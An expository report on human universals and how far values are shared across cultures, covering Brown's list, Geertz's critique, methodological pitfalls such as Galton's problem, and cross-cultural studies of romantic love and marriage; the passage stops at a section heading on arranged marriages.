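# Human universals and how much of what people value is shared across cultures

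## What it means for a value to be shared by all humans

Human universals are features of behaviour, thought and social life that every known people has. Anthropologists have studied them since the nineteenth century, mostly to learn what human nature consists of. Universals also bear on a practical question about values, the things people hold to be good and worth pursuing. If one person or a small group could settle the long-term future for everyone, how much of what everyone else values would that future contain? The answer depends partly on who decides, and partly on how much of what any one person values other people also value, and in how much detail.

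"Shared by all humans" can mean several things. Even if every society makes music, for instance, we would still not know whether most people in each one care about it, what kind they want, or what they would give up for it.

### Kinds of universal

The anthropologist Donald Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, sorts universals by how strictly they hold. An *absolute universal* is a trait found in every recorded society, such as play. A *near-universal* has a few known exceptions. Almost all peoples can make fire, but there are good reports of a very few who used fire without knowing how to start one.

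A *statistical universal* may be absent from many societies, but it appears across the world's regions more often than chance would predict. Brown's example is the word for the pupil of the eye, which in a surprisingly large number of unrelated languages refers to a little person, apparently because people everywhere see a small reflection of themselves in other people's eyes. A *conditional universal* has an if-then form. For example, if a culture prefers one hand for greetings and oaths, it prefers the right. Brown argues that the real universal in such cases is the rule or the mechanism behind it. Singh (2025), in the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Universals*, defines a statistical universal slightly differently, as a trait that passes a threshold the researcher set beforehand.

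All of these are claims about societies, and a society can have a trait that many of its members lack. Brown points out that all societies have music and dance, although not every individual sings or dances. Anthropologists also distinguish traits that a people recognizes itself ("emic" traits) from traits that only an observer would pick out ("etic" traits). For example, every language has grammar, even though some peoples have no concept of it. Brown thinks emic universals are probably much rarer than etic ones. This matters for values because people can hardly value something they have no concept of.

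### Capacity, practice, endorsement and priority

Even a well-established universal may be weak evidence of what people want. *Shared capacity* means that people everywhere can have an experience or do an activity. *Shared practice* means that the activity occurs in every society. *Shared endorsement* means that people everywhere consider the experience or activity good, and *shared priority* means that they rank it similarly against other goods.

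People can share a psychological capacity without all putting it into practice. Lullabies are very widespread, but the Northern Aché of Paraguay seem to have lost them after a series of population collapses. Singh concludes that the psychology behind lullabies looks universal, while singing them is only nearly universal. It is even more common for people to practice something without endorsing it. Brown's universals include aggression, gossip and lying, which few people would consider worth preserving.

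Religious devotion can be traced through all four levels. Brown's list of universal traits, *Human Universals* (2002), includes belief in the supernatural. The belief is common enough that psychologists look for shared tendencies underlying it, such as a readiness to detect a mind behind events. A shared capacity for religion is mostly inferred from religious practice, but the practice is very widespread. In *Hunter-Gatherers and the Origins of Religion*, Peoples and colleagues (2016) examined 33 hunter-gatherer societies from around the world and found that all of them had some form of animism, the belief that animals, places or objects have intentions of their own. The American polling organization Pew Research Center (2025) found that belief in an afterlife and in spirits in nature is also widespread across three dozen countries.

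The common practice is not very specific, though. Peoples and colleagues used a family tree of the 33 societies to estimate what their last common ancestors believed. They estimated that animism was the oldest trait. They could not determine whether those ancestors believed in an afterlife or had shamans, but the results suggested that the ancestors did not believe in gods or ancestral spirits who take an active part in human affairs. Much of what a modern Christian or Muslim would call religion is therefore not among the traits most likely to be ancient and universal.

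The view that religion helps society is widely held but has clear exceptions. For its report *Comparing Levels of Religious Nationalism Around the World*, Pew Research Center asked adults in 36 countries whether religion mostly helps or mostly hurts society. In the median country, 77% said it helps and 19% said it hurts. At least 90% said it helps in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Kenya and several other countries, while around half or more said it hurts in Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Views also differ within countries. Among Australians who pray daily, 85% think religion helps, compared with 37% of other Australians.

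Cultures differ widely in how much priority they give the same value. According to Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World*, 97% of adults in Bangladesh call religion very important in their lives, compared with 38% in the United States, 18% in France and South Korea, and 7% in Japan. People who share a religion also differ by country. Religion is very important to 92% of Christians in Kenya but 9% in Hungary, and to 82% of Hindus in India but 24% in the United States. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Religion's Importance Varies Around the World*, which uses a larger set of surveys covering 102 countries and territories between 2008 and 2023, reports a similar range, from 90% or more in Senegal, Mali and Tanzania to 10% or less in Estonia, Denmark and Finland.

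Pew's question is an imperfect test of priority because respondents did not have to weigh religion against family, comfort or freedom, and could call all of them very important. Still, differences in how people answer surveys can't easily explain a range from 7% to 97%. Priority matters a lot in practice because goods compete for time, space and resources. Two people who both approve of religion might arrange the future very differently if one would sacrifice a great deal for it and the other almost nothing.

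### Whose interests count

People who agree on what is good can still disagree about who should be provided with it. A person's *scope of concern* is the set of beings whose interests they count, which may include kin, neighbours, fellow believers, strangers, animals and people not yet born. Someone who thinks hunger is terrible may still be indifferent to the hunger of foreigners, and a list of shared goods would not reveal that indifference.

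A universal trait does not necessarily bring people into agreement. Brown's absolute universals include empathy, cooperation and reciprocity, but also ethnocentrism, the habit of favouring one's own group. If every people favours itself, all peoples share a trait that leads them to want different things. Brown suggests that modern nationalism and racism may be overgrown forms of a tendency that operated on a much smaller scale for many millennia.

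### Thick and thin value cores

In this report, the *value core* is the set of goods that nearly all people endorse, whatever their culture. How reassuring its existence is depends on how many goods it includes, how specific they are, and how similarly people rank them. A *thick* core includes many specific goods that people rank similarly, while a *thin* one includes few goods or only abstract ones.

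A core of shared values can include many important goods and still leave out much of what people care about. Family, music, fairness, beauty and worship would make a substantial list, but each is an abstraction that people encounter only in a *realization*, the form it takes in a particular culture, such as one kind of marriage or music. A person devoted to a monogamous marriage or a particular liturgy may find no substitute in someone else's version. On the evidence above, religious devotion would be a doubtful member of the core because many people deny that it does good, its common form is vague, and people's rankings of it vary almost as widely as possible.

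Brown gives three reasons why a single human nature would produce such variety. First, he argues, evolved motives direct people towards a small number of goals, which they can reach by a potentially infinite variety of means. Second, some mental mechanisms adjust to their surroundings. Some evidence suggests that people form their standard of facial beauty by averaging the faces they see, so the same mechanism produces different standards in different populations. Third, motives conflict, and local conditions affect how people compromise between them, as when people ignore hunger to keep the approval of others who are fasting.

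Brown means all this to reconcile cultural variety with a common human mind, and it plausibly does. It gives less support to the idea that humans share a substantial core of values. The shared goods will tend to be abstract if cultures have the same goals but pursue them by different means. And if each culture strikes its own compromise between motives, priorities will differ even where the motives are identical.

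### Why the evidence is hard to read

The oldest difficulty is *Galton's problem*, which is that societies that share ancestors or borrow from one another are not independent cases. Francis Galton raised it in response to a paper by the anthropologist Edward Tylor on marriage and descent (Galton 1889, *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*). Tonga and Tuvalu, for example, lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart and have similar customs, but both inherited them from the same Polynesian population, so treating them as separate inventions would count one invention twice.

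Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) tested 191 proposed conditional universals of grammar in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*. A typical one holds that languages with the order subject, object, verb tend to place words like "for" after the noun. When the researchers treated languages as independent, the data supported 174 of the proposed universals. Once they controlled for common descent and geographical proximity, 89 remained. They then tested whether the paired features had changed together along the family tree of languages, and 60 of the 89 passed. Galton's problem, the effect of shared ancestry and contact, can therefore explain much of the apparent universality, but not all of it. The remaining 60 are better evidence than the original 174 because unrelated languages repeatedly developed the same patterns.

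Most research on cultural values does not control for regional and historical ties between nations. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, reviewed 50 highly cited articles on cultural values and found that only 8% contained even one analysis with such a control. They also simulated nations whose traits clustered strongly by region but had no causal connection with one another. Ordinary regression wrongly reported a connection in up to 77% of runs, compared with the 5% expected by chance. When they reanalysed twelve published correlations concerning values or economic development, half were compatible with no association. Their study concerns claims about what causes national differences, but the same caution applies to counting countries that agree. A value shared by Spain and its former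 colonies is much weaker evidence of universality than one shared by the same number of unrelated nations.

An absolute universal is a trait that every society has. Common ancestry doesn't make such a trait any less universal, but it does leave the cause uncertain. Brown thinks that the earliest human populations already had tool making, fire and cooking, and that people took these practices with them wherever they went. Cooking could therefore be universal without an instinct for it. The cause doesn't matter for describing what people value now, but it does for predicting what they will continue to value, because a society can lose what it has to teach its children.

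Anthropologists built the *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample* to reduce Galton's problem when choosing which societies to compare. George Murdock and Douglas White sorted the roughly 1,200 peoples in Murdock's earlier atlas into about 200 clusters of related cultures. In 1969 they published a list of 186 societies, choosing one well-described society from each cluster they used. The list includes the Mbuti of central Africa, the ancient Romans and the Russians. Much of the work that uses the sample is *coded ethnography*, in which researchers read written accounts of each society and score whether a trait is present.

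The sample reduces statistical dependence between societies, but *Cultural Differences in Strength of Conformity Explained Through Pathogen Stress* (2018) cites evidence that significant dependence remains. Singh observes that such a small sample also leaves out much of human diversity. Coding is limited by the original accounts, which come from different observers, sometimes working long intervals apart. An observer who never mentions a trait may not have looked for it.

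Psychologists have the opposite problem, because their careful measurements come from an unusual slice of humanity. In *The Weirdest People in the World*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2009) asked how far findings from American university students apply to anyone else. They introduced the label *WEIRD samples* for participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Broader samples have since overturned some old assumptions. For example, Singh reports that an international team studied 20 languages and found no single order in how well people communicate about the senses, although Western thinkers since Aristotle had supposed that people everywhere communicate best about sight and hearing and worst about smell.

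Researchers who sample more cultures must also establish *measurement invariance*, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in each group. They usually check whether the same questions cluster together in every group, whether each question reflects the underlying trait equally strongly, and whether people with the same level of the trait give the same answers. Comparing national averages requires all three. The Big Five, a standard model of personality with five dimensions, fails the first check in some places. It fits wealthy industrialized populations, but the answers of the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, cluster along two dimensions, so comparing a Tsimane score on one of the five with an American score has no clear meaning.

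People in different cultures may even understand the word "religion" differently. *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in belief in God* notes that belief in *kami*, the nature spirits of Shinto, has survived relatively intact in urban Japan. Some Japanese who honour these spirits may not think of them when pollsters ask about religion, so the 7% figure could understate how much such beliefs matter in Japan. That explanation does not apply to Sweden, where only 12% of self-described Christians say religion is very important to them.

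Finally, few isolated societies are left to test. Schools, missions, markets and media have carried the same ideas nearly everywhere, and researchers cannot tell from a survey whether agreement spread in the past century or was always there. Brown recommends the documentary *First Contact*, which uses footage that Australian prospectors shot in the 1930s when they became the first outsiders to enter a highland valley in New Guinea. The two groups differed strikingly, yet they had much in common that neither could easily have borrowed from the other. Researchers can hardly count on another such meeting. Some now look for evidence about past peoples in old literature, music and painting, but most tests of universality still rely on living or recently studied peoples, who keep changing. The fieldwork that found no dance or lullabies among the Northern Aché ended in 2020, as the presence of Paraguayan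 missionaries was growing, and according to UC Davis' *Study Suggests Dance and Lullabies Aren't Universal Human Behaviors* the group may have acquired both since.

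## Lists of human universals and the charge that they are empty

The best-known attempt to list what all societies have in common is in Brown's 1991 book *Human Universals*. Most anthropologists at the time stressed the differences between cultures, and Brown initially did too. While he and his colleague Donald Symons were teaching a seminar on primate and human sexuality, Symons proposed a set of sex differences that he believed held in every culture. Brown bet him that he could find a society where all of them were reversed, and lost.

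At about the same time, researchers discredited several famous exceptions to supposed universals. Brown lists three in *Human Universals (1991)*, a later essay about how he came to write the book. Margaret Mead had reported in 1935 that women dominated men among the Tchambuli of New Guinea, and Deborah Gewertz refuted her in 1981. Mead had also written that Samoans did not suffer the usual stresses of adolescence, which Derek Freeman disputed in 1983. In the same year, Ekkehart Malotki refuted Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that the Hopi, a Native American people, had no sense of time. Freeman's criticisms of Mead caused an uproar among anthropologists, and he added to it in 1999 by arguing that her Samoan informants had hoaxed her. Brown accepts that a later book by Paul Shankman refuted the hoax claim but points out that Shankman did not try to show that Freeman's original conclusions were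 wrong.

Disproving a reported exception does not confirm a universal, because a real exception may still turn up. Dance is on Brown's list, for example, but the Northern Aché have since been found to lack it. Still, Brown had learned to distrust reports of peoples who lacked something found everywhere else. Anthropologists had written some of the most influential works in their field specifically to refute a supposed universal, so they had some motive to find exceptions.

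Brown nearly abandoned the book because others were already publishing so much on the subject. He changed his mind when he thought of presenting the universals as an ethnography of an imaginary tribe, the "Universal People". *211 Universal Human Traits*, on the educational website The Human Journey, condenses his chapter about them. In this version, the Universal People gossip, watch for lies, make string, mourn their dead, try to control the weather and never give one leader complete power.

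Brown relied on what ethnographers had already recorded, so an entry on the list means that he knew of no exception, not that anyone had checked every society. He concedes that most of the sampling behind claims of universality has not been rigorous.

### What is on the list

Most readers know the list from the appendix to the psychologist Steven Pinker's *The Blank Slate* (2002). That version, *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, has about 330 entries that Brown compiled in 1989 and about 40 that he added later. According to its headnote, the entries are mainly "surface" universals, which an ethnographer can see or hear, and the list leaves out near-universals and conditional universals.

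About half of the entries concern language, thought and feeling. They include antonyms, the logical notion of "not", the classification of plants, childhood fear of strangers and the facial expression of disgust. Perhaps another quarter describe social arrangements, such as kin groups, leaders, inheritance rules and the division of labour by age and sex. Many of the rest are tools, rituals and arts. The boundaries between these groups are loose, so someone else sorting the entries would get somewhat different totals.

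On a strict reading, perhaps half a dozen entries record that people everywhere consider something good, which is what shared endorsement requires. People admire generosity, prefer sweet foods, favour their own children and close kin, want a positive image of themselves, and give prestige to skilled speakers. Several more entries record disapproval of stinginess, murder, rape and incest between mother and son. A looser count would add everything that people plausibly value, including marriage, play, jokes, feasting, hospitality, healing, storytelling and religion. That might bring the total to sixty, about one entry in six, but ten of those are about music. Romantic love, which Brown elsewhere calls a universal, has no entry of its own.

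Even the entries about what people approve of are qualified. In the Human Journey's version, the Universal People "profess to admire generosity", which leaves open how generous they are. They forbid "unjustified" murder, but societies disagree about which killings are justified. They also hold their own group and outsiders to different ethical standards.

Brown's list also includes many things that nobody would want to preserve for their own sake, such as conflict, envy, insults, revenge, economic inequality, ethnocentrism and male dominance of public life. "Rape" and "rape proscribed" are consecutive entries. Rape occurs in every society, and every society condemns it in at least some circumstances, so a future that reproduced every human universal would include both the crime and the prohibition. Anyone who uses the list as a guide to human values therefore has to select from it, and the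 list provides no rule for selecting.

Brown wanted his list to show that human nature is richer than most social scientists then believed, and never offered it as a guide to values. For his purpose, an entry on envy is as useful as one on generosity. In an earlier summary, which the web page *Universal People* (2004) reproduces, Pinker describes the entries as products of a universal human nature interacting with the conditions of life in a human body, and cautions that they are not a list of instincts.

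In his later essay, Brown accepts two criticisms he received personally. One was that he should not have counted the Oedipus complex, Freud's idea that a boy desires his mother and resents his father, as a universal, because it depends on a doubtful three-part model of the mind. Brown says he would reconsider it if he revised the book. The other was that he should write a second edition, which he had no plans to do. He also thinks the list needs updating, since researchers have proposed many new universals and revised the claims about colour words that he had summarized. His main regret is that he did not argue against the philosopher Michel Foucault, whose denial of universals he thinks social scientists accepted far too readily.

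### Geertz's objection

The most influential criticism of such lists came before Brown's book. In his 1965 essay *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man*, the American anthropologist Clifford Geertz criticized an earlier generation of anthropologists, including Bronislaw Malinowski, George Murdock and Clyde Kluckhohn, who had drawn up lists of their own. He thought they had revived the old idea of a *consensus gentium*, a set of things that all mankind agrees to be right, real or attractive.

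Geertz argued that universals can tell us what human beings are only if they have real content, are tied to particular biological, psychological or social processes, and are more central to being human than the things that vary between peoples. He thought the lists failed all three tests, and the first failure matters most for the question of shared values.

Geertz's main example is religion. An Aztec priest who cut out a living victim's heart and a Zuni dancer who prayed for rain were both practising religion. A definition loose enough to cover both, such as a person's most basic orientation to reality, tells us almost nothing about either, and one detailed enough to describe what the Aztec was doing no longer fits the Zuni. Geertz saw the same problem in Kluckhohn's suggestion that all peoples believe in an afterlife, because a statement broad enough for Confucians, Calvinists and Zen Buddhists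 also tells us almost nothing. He made the same argument about marriage, trade and even shelter, and called such categories "fake universals", a term he borrowed from the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber.

Geertz also criticized Kluckhohn's attempt to find a universal value behind an open disagreement. Kluckhohn had observed that the Zuni prize restraint while the Kwakiutl of the Pacific Northwest encourage people to show off. He concluded that both peoples were loyal to one universal value, prizing the norms of their own culture. Geertz called this sheer evasion, and it is hard to disagree, since sharing that value would not help a Zuni who had to live by Kwakiutl standards.

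On the second test, Geertz accepted that one can always match an institution to a need, such as marriage to reproduction or dining customs to metabolism. But most institutions serve many needs, and he saw no precise way to test which need had produced which institution. Third, he argued that rare customs may reveal as much about humanity as common ones. He gave the example of sickle-cell anaemia, which is not universal but teaches us about human genetics.

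The third argument has little bearing on how much people agree, because a rare custom may be excellent evidence about the human mind and still be something that most people would hate. The first argument bears on agreement directly, but Geertz overstated it when he called the problem a logical conflict. Universals can be more or less detailed, but he assumed that a universal must have the same content everywhere, and so must be either complete in its detail or empty. Brown's list includes fairly specific universals that do not become false when spelled out, such as a taboo on incest between mother and son, a liking for sweet foods, and a range of 10 to 70 distinct speech sounds per language.

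Geertz's objection is much stronger against the list's entries on values. The specific entries are mostly about language, perception and kinship, while the entries for the goods people organize their lives around tend to be broad terms, such as "marriage", "aesthetics" and "belief in supernatural/religion".

### How Brown and others reply

Brown cites Geertz's essay as a notable case of an anthropologist denying or playing down universals. Brown's 2004 argument that people reach the same few goals by countless means also serves as a reply to Geertz. On this view, people share the motives and mental mechanisms behind their customs, while Geertz looked for uniformity in the customs themselves.

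Brown adds that we can find universal elements in a particular custom. Writing, the telephone and the word processor are all extensions of speech. Millions of songs, poems and stories from many places and periods celebrate the attraction between men and women, and he sees no good explanation except that the human mind is preoccupied with the subject. He also describes a *universal pool*, a limited set of options from which each society takes some. Words for relatives, for example, vary a great deal, but nearly all of the variation comes from a few contrasts, such as the relative's sex and generation. If other customs worked the same way, societies would differ within limits that researchers could map.

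This is a good answer to the charge that universals explain nothing, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know whether other people's values would satisfy them. Geertz wrote that Chartres is made of stone and glass, but that understanding it requires knowing it as a particular cathedral, built at a particular time by certain members of a particular society. Brown could rightly reply that the wish to worship, to impress and to make beautiful things also went into a Japanese shrine. Even so, a French Catholic who had lost Chartres would not accept the shrine as a replacement.

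The German anthropologist Christoph Antweiler takes a middle position in *Our Common Denominator* (2016), which he wrote partly to update Brown. He accepts Geertz's point that nobody can discover universals by a kind of opinion poll of the world's peoples, but he thinks careful comparison can find some that are not trivial. He also criticizes Brown for relying too heavily on evolutionary psychology, since a trait can be universal without being inborn. Antweiler takes seriously a more radical argument by the philosopher Elmar Holenstein, that people within one society differ from each other in the same ways and to the same degree as societies do. If Holenstein is right, the abstract agreement between cultures would be no weaker than the agreement between neighbours, and people would often find their neighbours' version of a good life unsatisfying too.

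Psychologists have tended to make the opposite mistake from the anthropologists Brown criticized. According to *Beyond Newton* (2024), most research in cognitive science still takes for granted that it is studying universals, despite at least half a century of criticism. In *Psychological Universals* (2005), Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed a more careful approach, in which they graded universals by how much people share. They compared mental processes to tools and asked whether people in every culture have the tool, whether they use it for the same purpose, and whether they use it equally readily.

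A process that some cultures lack is a *nonuniversal*. One example is the mental arithmetic of people trained on an abacus, who calculate by picturing the beads. If every culture has the process but uses it for different purposes, it is an *existential universal*. If every culture uses it for the same purpose but people in some cultures use it more readily or more often, it is a *functional universal*. The highest grade is an *accessibility universal*, a process that every culture has and uses for the same purpose, as readily and as often.

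Shame, which is on Brown's list, can show how the grades differ. If people everywhere could feel shame, but it mostly led them to repair a damaged relationship in one culture and to hide in another, it would be an existential universal. If it led to repair everywhere but came more easily to some peoples than to others, it would be a functional universal.

Norenzayan and Heine graded psychological processes, so their scheme does not apply directly to institutions or values. It still shows the limits of an entry such as "religion" or "music" on Brown's list, which establishes only that something exists everywhere. That is enough only for the lowest grade of universal. Even a higher grade would not show that peoples endorse the same things or give them the same priority, because two peoples could use the same process for the same purpose and still disagree about how much it matters.

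### Philosophers who accept an abstract core

Several philosophers have accepted something close to Geertz's description, an abstract common core with concrete local forms, without concluding that the core is worthless. They argue more from history, literature and reflection than from samples of societies, so their work is better evidence of what a shared core could be like than of how large it is.

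Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, begins *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of the 1989 demonstrations in Prague, where marchers carried signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". Walzer knew little about Czech life but understood at once that they wanted the government to stop lying, and that they wanted an end to arbitrary arrests and the privileges of the party elite. Almost anyone could have joined the march. But he thought that when the marchers came to design a health service or a school system, they would draw on their own history, and outsiders would have much less reason to agree with them.

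Walzer calls the first kind of morality thin and the second thick. He insists that people learn a thick morality from the start, rather than each culture building one on a thin foundation. The thin part becomes visible when a crisis leads strangers to recognize something of their own in each other's demands. It consists mainly of prohibitions on murder, torture, deceit and tyranny, which make it valuable as protection, but it offers far less guidance on what people should do with their lives once they are safe.

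In essays of the early 1990s, Martha Nussbaum proposed a "thick vague" account of the human good, which includes bodily health, pleasure and the avoidance of pain, the use of the senses and imagination, attachment to other people, practical reason, play, and concern for animals and nature. She called it thick to contrast it with John Rawls's "thin" theory of the good, which is limited to all-purpose means such as income and liberties. She called it vague because each society is meant to fill in the details. She also held that a large amount of one item cannot make up for the absence of another.

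In this report's terms, Nussbaum's core is thick in the number of goods it contains but thin in how specific they are. She regarded the vagueness as a strength because she thought a vaguely right account was better than a precisely wrong one. That may well be true for writing a constitution, but the vagueness leaves out much of what one would need to predict whether a stranger's idea of a good life would suit someone else.

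Isaiah Berlin, the British historian of ideas, set the limit differently. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) he argued that human values are many, objective, and often in conflict, as liberty is with equality and justice with mercy. He thought their number was finite, because a value has to lie within what he called the human horizon, meaning other people can at least imagine how someone could live by it. Elsewhere he gave the example of a person beyond that horizon, a man who sticks pins into people and sees no difference between that and sticking them into a tennis ball.

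Berlin's position resembles Brown's universal pool, a limited set of options from which each society takes only some. But in Berlin's account, all people share mainly an ability to understand one another's values, which falls well short of endorsing them. A modern pacifist can understand why a Homeric warrior lived for glory and still reject a world arranged for warriors.

### Marriage, from the abstract to the specific

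Cultures agree about marriage only when it is described in general terms. People everywhere form sexual relationships and bring up children, and every society has rules about both. Very few people would want a future without any of this, although many do not want children themselves.

Brown's entry on marriage is more specific. In the Human Journey's paraphrase, marriage is a publicly recognized right of sexual access to a woman whom others consider eligible to bear children. The right almost always belongs to a man, and sometimes to more than one. This definition is broad enough to fit nearly every society, but it omits love, companionship, consent and permanence. Many husbands and wives would say it leaves out everything they value about being married. It describes an institution from the outside, and a person could accept that the institution exists everywhere without endorsing it.

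Even at this level there may be an exception. Cai (2001), in *A Society without Fathers or Husbands*, reports that the Na, farmers in the Himalayan region of China, live without marriage. Brothers and sisters stay together all their lives and raise the sisters' children, while men visit their lovers at night. Some marriage does exist among the Na, however, so whether they refute the universality of marriage is a matter of interpretation. *Interpréter L'Exception. Une Société Qui Questionne L'Anthropologie de la Parenté* (2009) identifies the assumption behind the claim that they do, which is that the Na originally had no marriage and borrowed what they have from other peoples. Without that assumption, marriage would be marginal among the Na but still universal.

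Cultures no longer agree once marriage is described in a little more detail. Geertz mentions Himalayan polyandry, in which one woman has several husbands, the elaborate bride-price systems of Bantu-speaking Africa, and the intricate rules in Aboriginal Australia about who may marry whom. People who value marriage usually care about details such as how many spouses there are, who chooses them, whether love is a reason to marry, and whether the marriage can end. A woman who wants a monogamous marriage to a man she chooses does not get what she wants, even approximately, if she becomes her cousin's third wife.

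Other goods may be easier to accept in an unfamiliar form. Hosts in different cultures also disagree about whom they must take in, for how long, and what they owe a guest, but a traveller can often enjoy a foreign welcome without sharing the customs behind it. How much it matters that a value is described abstractly therefore depends on whether people can accept one form of it in place of another, and Brown's list does not include that information.

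The Na case also suggests that an institution such as marriage can be less widely shared than the benefits it provides. According to Cai, the Na observe the prohibition on incest, and they have sexual relationships, lifelong households, and adults who raise the children together. Brothers, sisters and lovers provide much of what other peoples expect from a husband or wife.

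## Romantic love, pair bonds and parental care in ethnographies and field surveys

Brown called romantic love a universal, disagreeing with the many scholars who once thought it was a European invention. The historian Lawrence Stone accepted that it might have arisen elsewhere, but only among elites with the leisure to cultivate it. If Stone was right, romantic love is a local addition to marriage that most people would not miss.

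### Looking for love in 166 societies

Jankowiak and Fischer (1992), in *A Cross-Cultural Perspective on Romantic Love*, tested Stone's view with coded ethnography. They used 166 of the 186 societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. They dropped the other twenty, mostly because they could find no reliable material or the ethnographers had not discussed courtship, marriage or family life.

They defined romantic love as an intense erotic attraction in which one person idealizes another and expects the feeling to last for some time. To separate it from the calmer affection of long marriages, they considered only the first two years of a relationship. They then looked for five indicators:

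- accounts of personal anguish and longing
- love songs or folklore about why lovers become involved
- elopement out of mutual affection
- statements by local people that passionate love exists
- a statement by the ethnographer that it does

Any one of these was enough. Sex in exchange for meat did not count, nor did an elopement if the ethnographer had left out the couple's motive.

Jankowiak and Fischer found romantic love in 147 of the 166 societies, or 88.5%. In 18 of the other 19, the ethnographers mentioned affairs but not why people had them. Only Allan Holmberg, who studied the Siriono of Bolivia, distinguished love from lust and then denied that love was present. Jankowiak and Fischer concluded that most of the negative cases were oversights and that romantic love is at least nearly universal.

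That is probably right, though the negative cases are less random than some later accounts suggest. Seven of the 19 were among the 26 African societies, and sub-Saharan Africa differed significantly from East Eurasia, yet the psychologist Stewart-Williams, in *Is Romantic Love a Western Invention?*, describes the negative cases as scattered around the globe. Jankowiak and Fischer attribute this difference to the sources. They could find folklore for only four of the African societies, and for none of the seven. Folklore had been their most productive kind of evidence, so the explanation is reasonable, but nobody can confirm it without better records.

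The method also strongly favored positive results, because a single folktale could establish that a society had romantic love but no evidence could establish that it didn't. In two cases Jankowiak and Fischer overruled ethnographers who had denied that love existed, because the ethnographers' own books described passionate involvement. This is a fair way to test whether societies share the capacity for love, since one convincing case refutes the claim that nobody in a society can fall in love.

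The figure of 88.5% is much weaker evidence of what people want, because it counts societies in which someone, in life or in a story, fell in love. Jankowiak and Fischer point out that not everyone falls in love even in societies that celebrate it, and they suspect that a larger share of Americans than of Yanomamo do. The figure also doesn't imply approval, because people in many societies fell in love despite severe penalties. In one of Jankowiak and Fischer's examples, a popular Chinese tale from the Song dynasty, a man falls in love with a woman engaged to someone else, and the couple elope and end up poor and isolated.

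### When love is a reason to marry

People can recognize love without thinking that anyone should marry for it. In *Love, Marriage, Family Organization and the Puzzle of Neolocality in Non-Industrial Societies*, de Munck, Korotayev and Ustyuzhanin (2022) rated how much love mattered to marriage in 109 societies.

| Rating | Meaning | Societies | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No love | No evidence of romantic love as a cultural form | 17 (16%) | Kpelle, Liberia |
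| Low | Love exists but is not a normal criterion for marriage | 39 (36%) | Santal, India |
| Medium | Love is prevalent but is not a criterion for marriage | 33 (30%) | Jívaro, Ecuador |
| High | Love is a criterion for marriage | 20 (18%) | Burmese |

Love was therefore a basis for marriage in fewer than one society in five. But people can feel love that their society does not approve of. Among the Jívaro, young men played love songs at sunset in the hope of making their sweethearts think of them, and couples who ran away together justified it by their love. A deserted husband could nevertheless kill the lover and slash his wife's scalp with a machete.

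Monogamy was the best predictor of a high rating. The odds of a higher rating were about five times as high in strictly monogamous societies as in those where more than a fifth of marriages were polygynous (one husband with several wives). Whether couples lived in nuclear families or set up house away from their relatives made no significant difference. But the regression did not control for common ancestry or region, so Galton's problem may have inflated the link with monogamy.

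De Munck and his colleagues required stronger evidence of romantic love than Jankowiak and Fischer did. They looked for love that two people shared and acted on, and did not accept poems, folktales or suicides for love as sufficient. In almost all of the 17 societies they classed as without love, an ethnographer had explicitly reported that people had no concept of it. Some of the 17 would probably still have passed Jankowiak and Fischer's easier test, so the two studies may disagree less than they appear to.

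Some of the evidence that love is absent in certain societies is also thin. When the anthropologist Caroline Bledsoe asked Kpelle women about married and single life, none mentioned love or companionship, but she thought embarrassment might have been part of the reason. A woman who expects no love from her husband may also have loved someone else. De Munck and colleagues conclude only that love is not a universal basis for choosing a spouse.

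Even where people fall in love, they may not express it by kissing, which many Westerners regard as the natural expression of love. Jankowiak, Volsche and Garcia (2015), in *Is the Romantic–Sexual Kiss a Near Human Universal?*, searched accounts of 168 cultures for lip-to-lip kissing between lovers and found it in 46%. There was no record of it in the other 54%, which does not prove that nobody did it. But some peoples consider it repulsive, according to WGBH's *Not Everybody Likes Kissing* (2015).

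### Asking people how much love matters

Surveys can ask about things ethnographers rarely recorded, including how much individuals value love. *Cross-cultural data on romantic love and mate preferences from 117,293 participants* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such survey, which collected answers in 45 languages from people in 175 countries. Only 97 of those countries had 30 or more participants, and 32 had more than a thousand. Most people answered online, and the researchers could not determine how well participants represented their countries. Women made up 84% of the sample in Greece and 5% in Ghana.

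One question in the survey comes close to measuring priority. Participants imagined someone who had every quality they wanted in a partner but whom they were not in love with, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to marry that person. In *Love as a Commitment Device*, Kowal, Bode and colleagues (2024) analysed the answers of 86,310 people in 90 countries. In nearly every country, participants on average valued love highly and were reluctant to marry without it.

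Country made surprisingly little difference. After the researchers allowed for national development and for individuals' gender, financial prospects and number of children, only about 7% of the remaining variation lay between countries. This fits Holenstein's suggestion that neighbours differ as much as cultures do fairly well. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a single question produces many careless or uncertain answers, which add to the variation within countries. The samples were also more alike than the countries themselves, since most participants were well educated and about a third were students.

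Participants in Ghana, Morocco and Iran gave love the least weight. Ghana's result may partly reflect its almost entirely male sample, because women valued love more than men in nearly every country. But the average gap was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, too small to explain a large difference. People in more developed countries gave love more weight, but within countries, people with poorer financial prospects gave it more weight.

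Most people in almost every modern country treat love as a condition of marriage, but it was a criterion in only 18% of non-industrial societies. Love may have become a higher priority over the last century as schools, films and wages spread, in which case it could become less important again in the next. Or young people may always have wanted to marry for love, and their elders overruled them. Ethnographers mostly recorded the rules for marriage, while the survey recorded private wishes, so we can't tell from this evidence which explanation is right.

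How often and how strongly people feel love also varies. *Love beyond east and west*, a 2025 study of love and selfhood, found that people who favour expressing themselves over keeping harmony more often feel in love, and the same pattern held between countries. In *Sex differences in romantic love*, people in countries with more gender inequality reported more intense love and falling in love more times. The researchers call that result preliminary, partly because they did not correct for similarities between neighbouring countries. De Munck's group earlier found that love was more often a basis for marriage where women had higher status. Both results could be true, since people may feel love intensely in places where love has little influence on whom they marry.

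### Love in arranged marriages

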